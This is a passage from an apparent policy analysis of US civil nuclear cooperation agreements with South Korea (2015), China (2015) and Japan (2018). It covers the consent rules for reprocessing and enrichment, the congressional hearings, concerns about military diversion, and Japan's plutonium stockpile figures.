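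The approvals meant that laboratories no longer needed a new determination each time they examined a fuel rod or made isotopes for cancer patients. South Korea could operate its Advanced Spent Fuel Conditioning Process Facility, which turns spent fuel from oxide into metal. Its exporters no longer had to seek American consent each time they sold a reactor with American parts to an approved country.

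The permission to ship spent fuel to Europe is more limited than the similar permission Japan received in 1988. South Korea may send the fuel there, but the two governments must agree on the form in which any recovered material returns and on how to guard it. The Nordic countries had accepted a similar arrangement in the 1980s. South Korea had no plans to use the permission at the time, according to Nikitin and Holt, though it might do so as its spent fuel accumulated.

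In *개정 한·미 원자력협력협정이 남긴 과제* ("Tasks Left by the Revised Korea–US Nuclear Cooperation Agreement", 2015), Moon Joo-hyun, a professor of nuclear engineering at Dongguk University, sets out the conditions for the activities left for later. To take pyroprocessing beyond the laboratory, South Korea would have to add new facilities to the annex and state each one's capacity, location, type of material and date of first delivery. Both governments and the IAEA would have to accept the safeguards and the physical security arrangements, and the safeguards would have to detect diversion in time and give early warning. South Korea would also have to keep its stock of recovered plutonium and other heavy elements at a reasonable level, based on a plan to use them as fast-reactor fuel. The process it used would have to leave the plutonium mixed with other elements.

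Under its 1988 agreement, Japan could list a new domestic plant without any such plan for the plutonium.

South Korea's own law was not ready either. Moon noted that the Nuclear Safety Act did not recognise enrichment as an activity, had no rules for sending spent fuel abroad and did not provide for a demonstration plant, the stage between research and commercial operation.

Some of the new terms were about status. The agreement gave South Korea the same consent rights over material it supplied to the United States as the United States had over American material, and a right to demand the return of its exports after a breach. Moon called this a symbolic promotion from a country that only imported technology, but acknowledged that the equality was nominal. Both governments also promised to respect each other's nuclear programmes, including enrichment and reprocessing, and not to interfere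 with them unduly. Japan had obtained a similar promise in 1988, but it also had the corresponding approvals.

The agreement created the High Level Bilateral Commission, through which the two countries consult on the unsettled questions. The US deputy secretary of energy and a South Korean vice foreign minister lead it. Its four working groups cover spent fuel, fuel supply, exports and export controls, and nuclear security. Countryman said that South Korea had requested the group on exports, and that this was the only point at which commercial interests had entered his instructions. World Nuclear News' *US and South Korea launch new commission* reported that the commission was launched in Washington in April 2016.

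Park told his industry audience that no other US nuclear agreement had such a commission. He thought South Korea could use it every year to make requests that came close to revising the agreement. If so, Seoul could reopen the question of consent before the agreement next expired. But the commission can only discuss such requests, and the United States has no duty to grant them.

### Why Seoul asked for a shorter term

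The new agreement has a first term of twenty years, shorter than the thirty that had become usual. Cardin took the shorter term as a sign of difficult negotiations and asked who had wanted it. Countryman said South Korea had suggested it, citing the pace of technological change. The United States had no objection, because Congress wanted a ceiling of thirty years.

Park confirmed this and presented the shorter term as an achievement his team had worked for until the end. The official summary printed with his talk calls twenty years the best length given the country's research plans and expected fuel needs. It adds that either side can end the agreement with one year's notice.

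South Korea asked for the earlier expiry date, though one might expect the supplier to want it. South Korea had not obtained its main request and wanted an early chance to ask again, whereas Japan had secured its approvals in 1988 and benefited from keeping them undisturbed for thirty years. By the end of South Korea's term, the joint study would have been finished for well over a decade, and Seoul hoped to have stronger technology to bargain with. A short term also carried some risk, because the United States could use the next negotiation to seek stricter terms, but Seoul evidently thought it more likely to gain than to lose.

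### The Senate hearing

Obama sent the agreement to Congress on 16 June 2015. Like Japan's in 1988, it could take effect unless Congress passed a law to block it. Cardin supported it as a fair compromise and had introduced legislation to approve it. Bob Corker, the committee's Republican chairman, thought it a mistake.

Corker mainly argued that the agreement would lead South Korea to expect approval for pyroprocessing. The administration had not approved it, he said, but was leaving South Korea "with a bread trail toward reprocessing". He predicted that the agreement would encourage South Korea to spend heavily on pyroprocessing, and that a later administration would then have to approve it or appear to have dealt in bad faith. Countryman answered that "a future decision is not prejudged" and that if President Park Geun-hye believed otherwise, someone had briefed her badly. Corker read out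 a *Korea Herald* headline saying the pact opened the door to enrichment and reprocessing rights, and doubted that anyone in Seoul understood the pact differently.

The agreement's text supported Countryman, but Corker's point did not depend on it. A partner's investment can make it harder to refuse a later request, even when nobody has promised anything. Countryman conceded part of this when he said the agreement "may create that expectation for some". But South Korea was already doing the research, and leaving pyroprocessing out of the agreement would not have stopped it.

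Corker also feared the effect on other countries. He believed South Korea had sought these terms because Japan had them and China was getting them, and he expected Saudi Arabia and Jordan to make the same case. He wanted the United States to hold partners to the so-called gold standard, a commitment not to enrich or reprocess. Countryman disliked the phrase and defended judging each country separately. He said no country had begun enriching or reprocessing in the previous eight years. That was true of operating plants, but Corker was talking about permissions, which could lead to plants much later.

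Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, had campaigned against pyroprocessing in the United States in 1996 because of its cost and proliferation risk. He now worried that Japan, South Korea and China would each use the others' plutonium programmes to justify their own. When Countryman told him that the agreement postponed the decision and did not open a door, Markey replied that the door was not locked. Countryman promised that the same concerns about cost and security would be "absolutely central" when the two governments took up the question in 2021.

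Corker asked whether it was US policy that South Korea should not develop reprocessing. Countryman would not say yes, and called it a policy decision to be made after the joint studies. The administration generally opposed the spread of reprocessing technology, so leaving the question open was a real concession to South Korea, though it did not give permission to reprocess.

Congress did not block the agreement, which took effect with an exchange of notes on 25 November 2015, twenty months after the original expiry date and almost four months before the extended one. A news report that day, *S. Korea, US ratify new civilian nuclear pact* (2015), said the agreement stopped short of granting the permission Seoul had wanted.

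### A path to consent, or only a procedure

Park argued that South Korea had won a route to everything it had asked for. He said that every option for spent fuel was now open in principle, and that the country could pursue all of them if it met the American conditions. He put the responsibility on South Korea to invest, train people and reach agreement at home, because without that preparation its government would get only talk from Washington.

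Under the agreement, the United States could refuse consent without breaking any promise, even if South Korea met every technical requirement. If the studies turned out well, both governments would still have to sign a further agreement, and the US energy secretary would first have to decide whether consent would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The Arms Control Association noted that the administration's assessment called that judgement "subjective" and said the agreement left the secretary "latitude" to make it.

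Later critics in South Korea focused on this point. Shim (2025), in *Toward a Mutually Complementary Revision of the ROK-US Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, complained that enrichment and reprocessing still needed explicit American consent case by case. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, wrote that the 2015 revision had "effectively barred" the country from making its own fuel. This slightly overstates the effect on enrichment, since South Korea had no enrichment plant for the agreement to stop and could in principle use uranium with no American link. But it describes the practical result well enough, and South Korea was still asking for the same rights ten years later.

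The United States kept control of the decision it cared about most. It also replaced an agreement older than the 1978 non-proliferation law with one that contained all the guarantees the law requires, and it protected its companies' trade. In return, it approved work that posed little proliferation risk and agreed to keep discussing the rest.

South Korea's clearest gains were easier exports and routine research, which attracted the least attention in the Senate. On reprocessing and enrichment, it obtained a procedure that committed the United States to study the question with South Korea and discuss the findings at a senior level. This had some value, because Washington could have refused to begin such a study under the old agreement. Moon called the agreement only a first step towards an independent fuel cycle, which is a fairer description than Park's.

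## China in 2015: a thirty-year renewal despite fears of military use

In April 2015, the same month American and South Korean negotiators initialled their text, Obama sent Congress a new agreement with China to replace the one expiring on 30 December. China already had nuclear weapons and its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, so Washington could not hope to deny it those technologies, as it hoped to do with South Korea. Congress instead debated whether American reactor technology would help the Chinese military.

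### Nearly thirteen years before the first agreement took effect

Negotiations on the first agreement began in 1981. China thought US consent rights over enrichment and reprocessing infringed its sovereignty. The two sides compromised in time for Reagan's visit to Beijing, where he watched officials initial the text on 30 April 1984. Under the compromise, if China wanted to reprocess, the governments would consult at once and "seek agreement within six months" on long-term arrangements, and the United States would consider the request favourably. The administration maintained that China still could not proceed over an American objection. Thomas Roberts, acting chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, accepted that the text was legal. But the Congressional Research Service reports that he told Reagan, in a then-classified memorandum, that he would have preferred a clear statement of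 the US right to consent.

Reagan did not submit the agreement for another fifteen months. Senator Alan Cranston had reported in May 1984 that Chinese technicians were at a suspected nuclear weapons plant in Pakistan, and the administration wanted assurances from Beijing first. Some of the assurances it received were only oral. Edward Markey, then in the House, complained that an American ambassador had written down his own understanding of Chinese policy, and that Chinese officials had reportedly nodded but declined to sign it.

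Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 but barred all export licences under it until the president had certified three things: that the arrangements for checking peaceful use were effective, that China had given more details of its non-proliferation policy and nothing in them triggered the US ban on exports to proliferators, and that the promise of favourable consideration did not bind the United States.

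The agreement formally entered into force on 30 December 1985, but neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush signed the certifications. Clinton later told Congress that the obstacle had been continuing contact between Chinese entities and Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. After Chinese troops killed demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989, Congress passed a law suspending nuclear cooperation and requiring a further certification.

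By 1997 Westinghouse and other companies were lobbying for access to a market worth as much as $50 billion, and Clinton's officials wanted to make the certification the centrepiece of a state visit by Jiang Zemin. Shortly before the summit, China joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters, and promised in a confidential letter not to begin new nuclear projects in Iran. That year it also agreed to cancel the transfer of a uranium conversion plant to Iran. Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998, and the congressional review ended on 18 March.

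Countryman presented both the South Korean agreement and the new Chinese one to Congress. He credited the old conditions with ending Chinese support for the Iranian and Pakistani weapons programmes, and linked them to China's entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The dates only partly support him. China joined the treaty in 1992, when American sanctions left little prospect of nuclear trade, and the suppliers' group in 2004, six years after Clinton's certification. China's promises about Iran fit his argument much better, because it made them just before a summit at which it hoped to get the agreement working.

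The conditions gave Washington bargaining power because China was waiting for trade it had never had. But they also shortened the period in which trade was possible. The agreement's thirty-year term began in December 1985, and American companies could not sell reactors to China until 1998, which left less than eighteen years. Even then, trade started slowly. By April 2000 the Department of Energy was holding up sixteen applications to export technology, because the United States wanted a blanket assurance that China would not pass the technology on, while China offered assurances case by case. The two governments agreed on a procedure for the assurances in September 2003, and in 2007 Westinghouse sold China four AP1000 reactors for $8 billion.

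### The review in 2015

The new agreement took about two and a half years to negotiate. On 10 April 2015 the White House (2015) issued Obama's formal finding that the agreement would not pose an "unreasonable risk" to American security. The two governments signed it in Beijing three days later. Obama submitted it to Congress on 21 April with a message, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*, in which he promised two classified annexes and a separate intelligence analysis of China's export controls.

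Senators heard the classified evidence on the evening of 11 May and held a public hearing the next day, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Civil Nuclear Agreement with China* (2018). Corker closed the hearing by suggesting that the Senate might attach conditions, as Congress had in 1985. Two House members introduced a resolution of approval that month, and on 15 July Senators Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton introduced one expressing "disfavor". Neither chamber acted on them before the review period ended on 31 July. Bradley, a journalist covering nuclear security, noted that lawmakers had not challenged the agreement despite their recent concern about diversion. The new agreement took effect on 29 October, two months before the old one would have expired.

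Critics had not expected to stop the renewal. Henry Sokolski, head of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a research group in Washington, told two House subcommittees on 16 July, "Nobody is blocking this deal" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Reviewing the U.S. China Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2015). He thought blocking it would be a mistake and wanted Congress to impose on the president conditions that did not need China's consent.

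The administration warned against letting the agreement lapse. Countryman said a lapse would stop all significant nuclear trade and probably suspend the talks in which American officials pressed China to control its exports. American companies would also lose the technology and hardware they had already put into joint ventures in China, because the United States had no right to recover them at expiry. Frank Klotz, head of the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, said American industry would be "essentially cut off" from the market.

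That claim was too strong. Klotz himself said in a written answer to Rubio that even after a lapse, the energy secretary could still authorise companies to sell blueprints and consulting services. The 1985 agreement also allowed the two governments to extend it by mutual consent, as JAEA pointed out, so they could have kept it in force if the talks had run late.

Several senators thought the administration had wasted an opportunity. Cardin called the agreement a "golden opportunity" to press China over companies that supplied Iran and North Korea. When Senator Robert Menendez asked whether the negotiators had raised this subject, Countryman said he had raised it constantly in other talks but not in this negotiation. Menendez then asked whether the United States wanted the agreement more than China did, and Countryman answered, "I do not know." He told the House in July that the agreement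 was "not a lever" for extracting concessions in unrelated fields.

That is hard to reconcile with the credit he gave to the conditions of 1985, but the American position had changed. In the 1990s the United States could withhold a trade that had not begun, whereas in 2015 refusing to renew would have hurt American companies with reactors half built in China. The negotiators used the renewal to get better controls on the American exports themselves, which Countryman said took repeated intervention by senior officials.

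### What changed in the text

The table compares the main clauses, using the treaty published by the State Department, the Congressional Research Service's account and the officials' testimony.

| Subject | 1985 agreement | 2015 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing | Consult, and seek agreement within six months | Consent given, once both sides agree on arrangements and procedures |
| Enrichment | Subject to the same clause as reprocessing | Permitted below 20 per cent uranium-235 |
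| Checks on material | Exchanges of information and American visits | IAEA safeguards, with US checks as a fallback |
| By-products | No yearly exchange | Yearly exchange of information, including on tritium, a gas used in some nuclear weapons |
| Technology transfers | Chinese assurances obtained separately | Assurances built into the agreement, with lists of pre-approved activities and entities |
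| Response to a breach | Right to cease cooperation | Right to suspend it temporarily or cease it |
| Term | 30 years, extendable by mutual consent | 30 years; either side may leave on one year's notice |

China never obtained arrangements for reprocessing under the 1985 clause. Countryman defended the new consent by arguing that China had developed numerous enrichment and reprocessing plants on its own, so an American refusal would have no practical effect. That is a good reason to think refusal would not have limited China's abilities, but a weaker one for giving up a say over American material. Sokolski pointed out that the US agreement with Russia, which had even more reprocessing experience, still required case-by-case approval.

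The consent also depends on where China reprocesses. In a country with nuclear weapons, the government gives the IAEA a list of civil facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. The agreement requires China to reprocess at a facility where the IAEA applies safeguards. If none exists, or if both governments agree in writing that the existing ones are too small or unsuitable, China may use a facility that is only on the list. Sharon Squassoni of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, warned that the IAEA might never inspect such a plant. Countryman expected the problem not to arise because France was negotiating to build a reprocessing plant in China under full safeguards, but a decade later no French plant existed.

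China may use any plutonium it separates only at facilities both governments have accepted. Under another clause, both governments should balance supply and demand when managing separated plutonium, but they may keep "reasonable working stocks" of unspecified size. Squassoni called this clause a mild reminder of the risks, and either side would probably struggle to prove that the other had breached it.

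If China stopped carrying out its IAEA safeguards agreement, the two governments would have to set up an alternative. The United States could then review facility designs, examine records and appoint inspectors. Countryman considered this situation unlikely, and the United States would need Chinese cooperation to use these powers.

### The yearly lists

Technology transfers had caused the delays after 1998. Under the older system, an American company applied to the Department of Energy, which consulted other agencies. The State Department then had to ask Beijing for a written assurance that the recipient would use the technology peacefully and not pass it on. Klotz said waiting for these assurances had slowed approvals.

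The 2015 agreement makes the assurances part of the treaty and creates two lists, one of activities and technologies and the other of companies and institutions, which the governments update every year. When either government authorises the transfer of a listed technology to a listed recipient, it notifies the other without seeking a new assurance. The Department of Energy still reviews the application with the other agencies. The system excludes technology for enrichment and reprocessing plants unless the two countries amend the agreement.

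Matt Salmon, who chaired the House hearing, thought that China's likely misuse of earlier exports was a reason to tighten approvals, and that the new system loosened them. Daniel Lipman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, disagreed. He argued that a Chinese company that misused technology would now put its government in breach of a treaty, which he considered much more serious than a breach of export rules.

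Lipman was right about the law, but a breach matters only if Washington is prepared to act on it. The officials had just explained how damaging it would be to stop cooperation. Much therefore depended on which companies were listed. JAEA noted in 2015 that neither list was public, so outsiders could not judge how careful the governments had been. Squassoni suggested regular reports to Congress on how well the system worked, and Lipman accepted the idea.

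### Coolant pumps and submarines

The most specific allegation concerned the pumps that push cooling water through an AP1000 reactor. In many reactors, the pump's motor sits outside and turns a shaft that passes through seals, which can leak. The AP1000 uses "canned" pumps, with the motor and pump sealed in one casing. According to Menendez, the American company Curtiss-Wright makes such pumps for US Navy submarines and a scaled-up version for the AP1000. Ted Poe, who co-chaired the House hearing, said the pumps helped submarines run quietly. If China's navy learned to build them, it could make its submarines harder to find.

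Ed Royce, later chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had raised this with the defence secretary in 2007. Sokolski said the government had told Royce not to worry. He also said officials now believed China probably had diverted the technology, but avoided saying so because of the legal consequences.

Officials confirmed much less in public. Countryman said that passing American civil technology to the naval programme would violate both the old and new agreements. He also said there was "no doubt" that China would try to benefit militarily as well as commercially from technology transfer, and that the licensing system existed to prevent this. When Menendez asked whether China was trying to use the pumps for submarines, Countryman would answer only in a classified setting. Rubio asked in writing when the government had first learned of potential diversion, and Countryman referred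 him to the intelligence agencies.

Corker nevertheless said the witnesses had clearly stated that China was violating the existing agreement, though neither had said so in the open session. Senators may have heard more the night before, and an official who knew the suspicion was baseless would have had good reason to say so. But the public evidence shows only that China had a motive and an opportunity, not that a Chinese submarine contains anything learned from an AP1000.

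The officials replied that naval reactor experts had briefed Congress and that Obama had still judged the risk acceptable. In the annual defence act signed that November, Congress required intelligence and naval officials to assess the risk of diversion before the energy secretary could approve certain technology exports to nuclear-weapon states such as China and Russia.

### Plutonium from American-designed reactors

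Sokolski's centre warned that China might want many more nuclear weapons over the next thirty years and could take plutonium for them from its civil plants faster than anyone could respond. Nobody at the hearings produced evidence that China had already done this with US-obligated fuel.

The Congressional Research Service thought such a diversion improbable. China had an estimated 1.8 tonnes of military plutonium, made in dedicated reactors, and seemed unlikely to expand its arsenal much. It also mined and imported uranium. Plutonium from an ordinary power reactor contains isotopes that weapon designers prefer to avoid, and no country had used reactors of this type to supply its weapons programme. The service also cited Australia, which had sold uranium to China under similar conditions and reported that it could account for all of it.

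Experts widely accept that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in a bomb, and an operator can get better material by removing the fuel early. Australia's accounts covered uranium in power stations, so they could not show what China would do with separated plutonium in a crisis. The best of these arguments was that China had easier ways of making weapons. It could build military reactors or use civil ones with no American link, without breaking a treaty with its main rival.

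Like Markey, Sokolski also feared that approval for China would encourage Japan and South Korea to reprocess. Countryman's point that China already had the technology did not address this fear, because it concerned only China's own capabilities.

### Stolen designs

In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five members of the Chinese military with hacking into American companies. Markey, by then a senator, told the hearing that the alleged thefts took place in 2010 and 2011 and included information about the AP1000. Westinghouse had already agreed to transfer much of that technology under its 2007 contract. Sokolski suspected that China wanted to make the remaining parts at home.

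Markey added that Chinese nationals had unescorted access to five American nuclear power plants for two months during the same period, and asked whether any of them had helped the hackers. Countryman said he could not answer, and noted that American experts had similar access to Chinese plants. The public record contains a detailed criminal charge against the officers but no evidence connecting the visitors to them.

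The case exposed a gap that better terms could not easily close. The agreement's ban on military use covers only technology "transferred pursuant to this Agreement", which does not include a design stolen from a company's server. To respond to such a theft, the United States would have to rely on criminal law, sanctions or a general threat to stop cooperating.

### Reactors for Pakistan and missile parts for Iran

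Officials confirmed the complaint about Pakistan. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, the other members accepted that it would finish the reactors it had already begun in Pakistan. China later agreed to build more, although the group's rules forbid such sales to a country that does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. In its own assessment, the administration called the later deals inconsistent with China's commitments. Countryman said China would call this a dispute over interpretation.

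All the Pakistani reactors were to be under IAEA safeguards, and nobody at the hearings showed that they contained American technology. Building them therefore did not breach the US–Chinese agreement, but it gave Congress a reason to worry about how China would interpret its other promises.

The evidence about private exporters was also firm. The best-known was Li Fangwei, also called Karl Lee, whom Countryman described as a primary procurement agent for Iran's ballistic missile programme. American prosecutors had charged him in April 2014, and the US government had offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. Markey said Lee had used shell companies and sixteen aliases. Countryman agreed that Lee remained active and that China did not enforce its export rules to the American standard.

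Markey and Countryman disagreed about why China had not stopped Lee. Markey observed that the Chinese government could jail journalists and feminists, and suspected that it used Lee to do favours for Iran without involving itself directly. Countryman thought China lacked both enforcement capacity and political will. He said its state-owned companies had stopped supplying such technology to Iran and North Korea, and that the problem now lay with private firms and brokers. Markey offered no direct evidence that the government directed Lee, but his examples make it hard to believe that China was unable to stop him.

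Menendez proposed requiring certification that China was fully cooperating against missile exporters before further reactors could be licensed. Countryman said he could certify "an improving trend" but not complete satisfaction. A requirement of full cooperation would have blocked the trade, as the 1985 conditions had, and Congress did not adopt one.

### The commercial case

China had 26 operating reactors in 2015, 23 under construction and plans for up to 100 more by 2030. Russia, France, Japan and South Korea could all compete for the work. Lipman, a former Westinghouse executive, said more than forty American companies were doing business in China and had made $12 billion in sales, with another $30 billion to $60 billion under negotiation. He expected the new agreement to support 30,000 to 35,000 direct jobs over its life.

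Much of that money would not have gone to Americans. Westinghouse valued the next six reactors at $25 billion but put the potential American content at $2.5 billion, or 10 per cent. About 30 per cent of the work on the first four had been done in the United States. Westinghouse acknowledged that its share would fall as Chinese companies learned to make the parts, as had happened in South Korea. As a partner comes to rely less on its supplier, it has less to lose if the agreement expires.

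The contract also helped China become a competitor. Chinese engineers had developed the CAP1400, a larger version of the AP1000. Westinghouse's contract allowed China to export it to any country except the United States and Japan, subject to American export law. Klotz said China would need US consent if the reactor contained American technology, but officials would have to judge case by case how far the Chinese had modified it. Representative Gerald Connolly replied that if he were a Chinese lawyer, he would see "a big hole" in that rule. Klotz could not say that China had accepted the American view, because the question had not yet come up.

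Countryman and Klotz argued that American engineers working in China improved safety and gave Washington insight into the Chinese programme that it would otherwise lose. Klotz also said his agency trained more than 100 Chinese officials a year in export control. Countryman defended the thirty-year term by saying that it gave suppliers certainty and that the United States could suspend cooperation or leave the agreement whenever it needed to. Corker welcomed the end date because the committee had objected to agreements with no expiry.

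### How the forecasts turned out

In 2015 the Pentagon expected China to maintain a "limited, but survivable, nuclear force", and the Congressional Research Service relied on that forecast when it judged diversion to military use improbable. A non-governmental estimate at the time put China's stockpile at about 250 warheads. In its annual report of December 2025, the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. The 2015 forecast was about the near future, so it was a poor guide to an agreement lasting until 2045.

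The growth also weakens the argument that China had all the plutonium it needed. By Sokolski's rule of thumb of four or five kilograms per bomb, the 1.8 tonnes estimated in 2015 would make 360 to 450 weapons. Independent experts later raised their estimate to about 2.9 tonnes, enough for roughly 580 to 725. An arsenal of 1,000 would probably require new plutonium, unless Chinese designs use considerably less.

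China has meanwhile become more secretive about its civil plutonium stock. It used to report the amount to the IAEA each year under voluntary guidelines, but stopped after reporting 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016. At the time, it was building reprocessing plants in Gansu province and two fast reactors on the coast at Xiapu. Fast reactors can produce plutonium very well suited to weapons, and the Pentagon has said that China will probably use these plants for its weapons programme.

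None of this shows that China has diverted US-obligated material. The reactors at Xiapu are Chinese designs, and their initial fuel came from Russia. The analysts of 2015 were wrong about how many weapons China would want, but so far they have been right that it would not need American-designed reactors to make them.

The commercial forecasts were also inaccurate. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and its four Chinese reactors entered service years late, in 2018 and early 2019. China went on to build its own versions of the AP1000 and a separate Chinese design, the Hualong One, instead of buying additional complete reactors from Westinghouse. It had roughly 60 reactors operating by 2026, far short of the 2015 plan.

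In 2016 federal prosecutors charged China General Nuclear, a large state-owned power company, with recruiting American experts to help it make reactor components without the energy secretary's permission. Allen Ho, an engineer charged alongside the company, pleaded guilty in 2017. The case proved that someone had evaded the licensing system on behalf of a state company, but the offence was unauthorised assistance, not military use.

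In October 2018 the Department of Energy announced restrictions that it said would prevent "illegal diversion" of civil nuclear technology to military and other unauthorised uses. It would normally refuse new technology transfers to China, anything connected with small or advanced reactors, and all exports to China General Nuclear. Work under existing AP1000 authorisations could continue. The government was now openly making the allegation that its witnesses had avoided in 2015, but it still published no evidence about the pumps.

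The US government then added further limits. The Commerce Department put China General Nuclear on its trade blacklist in August 2019, accusing it of seeking American technology for military use. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped exporters from using general licences to ship radioactive material to the company. In August 2023 the commission began requiring a specific licence for exports of nuclear material to anyone in China, and the Commerce Department did the same for some generators, containers and software meant for nuclear plants. During the trade dispute of 2025, the Commerce Department suspended American suppliers' existing licences to sell parts to Chinese power stations.

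The United States did all this without suspending the agreement or giving notice to end it. Each export still needed a licence, so the government could restrict trade in 2018 with 27 years of the term left. The agreement remained in force in 2026, and its conditions still bound China.

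## Japan in 2018: automatic continuation and the plutonium stockpile

The first thirty-year term of Japan's agreement ended in July 2018. China's agreement had needed a new text and a review by Congress to continue past 2015, but Japan's continued automatically on 17 July with the same provisions, including the advance consent that had divided Congress in 1988. At the time, Japan owned about 47 tonnes of separated plutonium. Two weeks later, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government body that sets basic nuclear policy, announced that the country would reduce the stockpile.

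### What Article 16 provides

Under Article 16 of the 1987 *Agreement for Cooperation*, a government that gives the six months' notice does not have to state a reason. To end the agreement in July 2018, a government would have had to give written notice by mid-January.

The article also lists the provisions that would remain in force after termination, including the definitions, the test for when an item leaves the agreement's control, and the articles on storage, transfer, reprocessing, enrichment, physical protection, peaceful use, safeguards, long-term approvals, the return of exports and disputes. Termination would mainly end the provisions under which the two countries supply each other.

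Only the rules for ending the agreement changed on 17 July. Until then, the United States could withdraw Japan's approvals only by citing a breach or some other exceptional case. Afterwards it could end the agreement by giving notice, without accusing Japan of anything. Japan gained the same right but had little use for it, because it wanted above all to keep the approvals.

The effect of a notice on those approvals is uncertain. The 1988 Implementing Agreement was to last only as long as the main one, so Washington could argue that its consent would end with them. Japan could reply that Article 11 survives and obliges both governments to make long-term arrangements and "perform in good faith" what they have arranged. Washington could answer that the same article requires the arrangements to be consistent with preventing proliferation and with each country's security interests. Neither government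 could force a ruling, because a dispute goes to arbitration only if both agree. This would leave a legal risk for any company planning to run a reprocessing plant for forty years.

Taro Kono, Japan's foreign minister, called the new arrangement "unstable". He had a point about the timing as well as the law, because the notice period is six months and a new American agreement takes more than a year on average. Unless the two governments had a replacement almost ready, giving notice would probably interrupt nuclear trade.

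### Why neither government asked for new terms

Either government could have asked for a review before the first term ended, but neither did (Montgomery, *U.S., Japan Extend Nuclear Agreement*, Arms Control Association). Their reasons are easy to infer from the positions they had taken elsewhere.

Japan already had the US approval for reprocessing that South Korea had just failed to get. Replacing the six-month clause with another long fixed term would have made that approval more secure, but opening talks would have put it at risk. Washington could have asked for something in return, most obviously a limit on reprocessing.

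The United States would have had to submit a replacement agreement to Congress, where the old dispute over giving consent thirty years in advance could have restarted. American negotiators would also have had little leverage, since Japan could have prolonged the talks while the existing terms stayed in force. And renewing advance consent would have set a new precedent for South Korea and others to cite, whereas automatic continuation required no US signature.

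American officials instead pursued the plutonium question outside the treaty. Montgomery cites a *Nikkei Asian Review* report that the United States demanded that Japan work to reduce its stockpile before the pact continued. The National Security Archive cites a Reuters story that pressure from the United States and China influenced Japan's decision. These are press accounts of private conversations, so they establish that Washington raised the subject but not what, if anything, it threatened.

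### How 47 tonnes built up

Japan's stated principle is not to possess plutonium without a specific purpose. Its stockpile grew anyway because plants kept separating plutonium while the reactors meant to use it were not working.

From the 1970s, Japanese utilities contracted with British and French companies to reprocess their spent fuel. The European plants reprocessed it on their own schedules and credited the plutonium to its Japanese owners, whether or not Japan had a reactor ready to use it. Plants in Japan produced a smaller amount of plutonium, first at Tokai and later in test runs at Rokkasho, in Aomori Prefecture.

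Japan originally planned to use the plutonium in fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. It built a prototype called Monju, which began a chain reaction in 1994. In December 1995 Monju's sodium coolant leaked and caught fire, and the operator concealed video of the damage. The reactor did not run again until May 2010. That August a fuel-handling machine fell into the reactor vessel. In December 2016 the government decided to dismantle the plant, which had operated for about 250 days in all.

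The fallback was to put MOX fuel into ordinary power reactors. In most of them, MOX can make up no more than a third of the core, so the plan needed many reactors and the consent of many local governments. That consent became harder to get after British Nuclear Fuels admitted in 1999 that it had falsified quality records for MOX fuel made for the Takahama plant, and harder still after the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records at its reactors. Commercial use of MOX began only in late 2009.

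The Fukushima accident followed in March 2011. One of the three reactors that melted down had been running partly on MOX fuel. Every other Japanese reactor eventually shut down, and each had to pass a stricter safety review before it could restart. Britain also closed the Sellafield plant that was supposed to turn Japanese plutonium into fuel, because the plant's main customers no longer had reactors running. Britain still holds nearly half of Japan's plutonium and has no plant that can make it into fuel.

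In 2009 the utilities aimed to have 16 to 18 reactors using MOX fuel by 2015. In 2020 they cut the goal to 12 by 2030, according to *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts who want to reduce stocks of weapon-usable material. In 2026 four reactors were using MOX fuel: two at Takahama, one at Ikata and one at Genkai.

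Montgomery reported that by the time of the 2018 continuation, Japan's plutonium stockpile was enough for around 6,000 warheads. Dividing the 47 tonnes by the eight kilograms per warhead that the IAEA uses for planning gives about that number. The estimate measures the size of the stockpile and is not evidence of a Japanese weapons programme. About ten tonnes of the plutonium were in Japan.

### The policy of July 2018 and the yearly figures

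The commission adopted its *Basic Principles on Japan's Utilization of Plutonium* on 31 July 2018. The main commitments were to reduce the stockpile and not let it exceed the existing level. Japan would reprocess only as much fuel as it needed to supply its MOX reactors. The companies would keep as little plutonium as possible between separation and use, help one another use up the plutonium held in Europe, and publish their plans every year.

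Japan has some means of carrying out the policy. A public body created under a 2016 law decides how much fuel Rokkasho will reprocess, and the industry minister must approve its plan. Japan Nuclear Fuel (2026), the utilities' company that owns the plant, acknowledges in its operating plan that the final quantities must follow the 2018 principles. But, as Montgomery noted, the commission set no target or date.

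The government publishes figures for the stock as of the end of each calendar year. The table gives the official figures in tonnes, and they may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| End of year | In Japan | In Britain | In France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10.5 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 47.3 |
| 2018 | 9.0 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 45.7 |
| 2019 | 8.9 | 21.2 | 15.4 | 45.5 |
| 2020 | 8.9 | 21.8 | 15.4 | 46.1 |
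| 2021 | 9.3 | 21.8 | 14.8 | 45.8 |
| 2022 | 9.3 | 21.8 | 14.1 | 45.1 |
| 2023 | 8.6 | 21.7 | 14.1 | 44.5 |
| 2024 | 8.6 | 21.7 | 14.1 | 44.4 |
| 2025 | 9.9 | 21.7 | 12.8 | 44.4 |

The total fell by 2.9 tonnes in eight years, or about 6 per cent. More than half of that drop came in 2018, when utilities used more MOX fuel at Takahama and Genkai (The Japan Times, 2019). Companies order MOX fuel years ahead, so a policy adopted at the end of July can't have caused much of that year's drop.

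The rise in 2020 was a bookkeeping change. Britain had finished reprocessing Japanese fuel but still owed the fuel's owners 0.6 tonnes of plutonium, which it credited to them that year.

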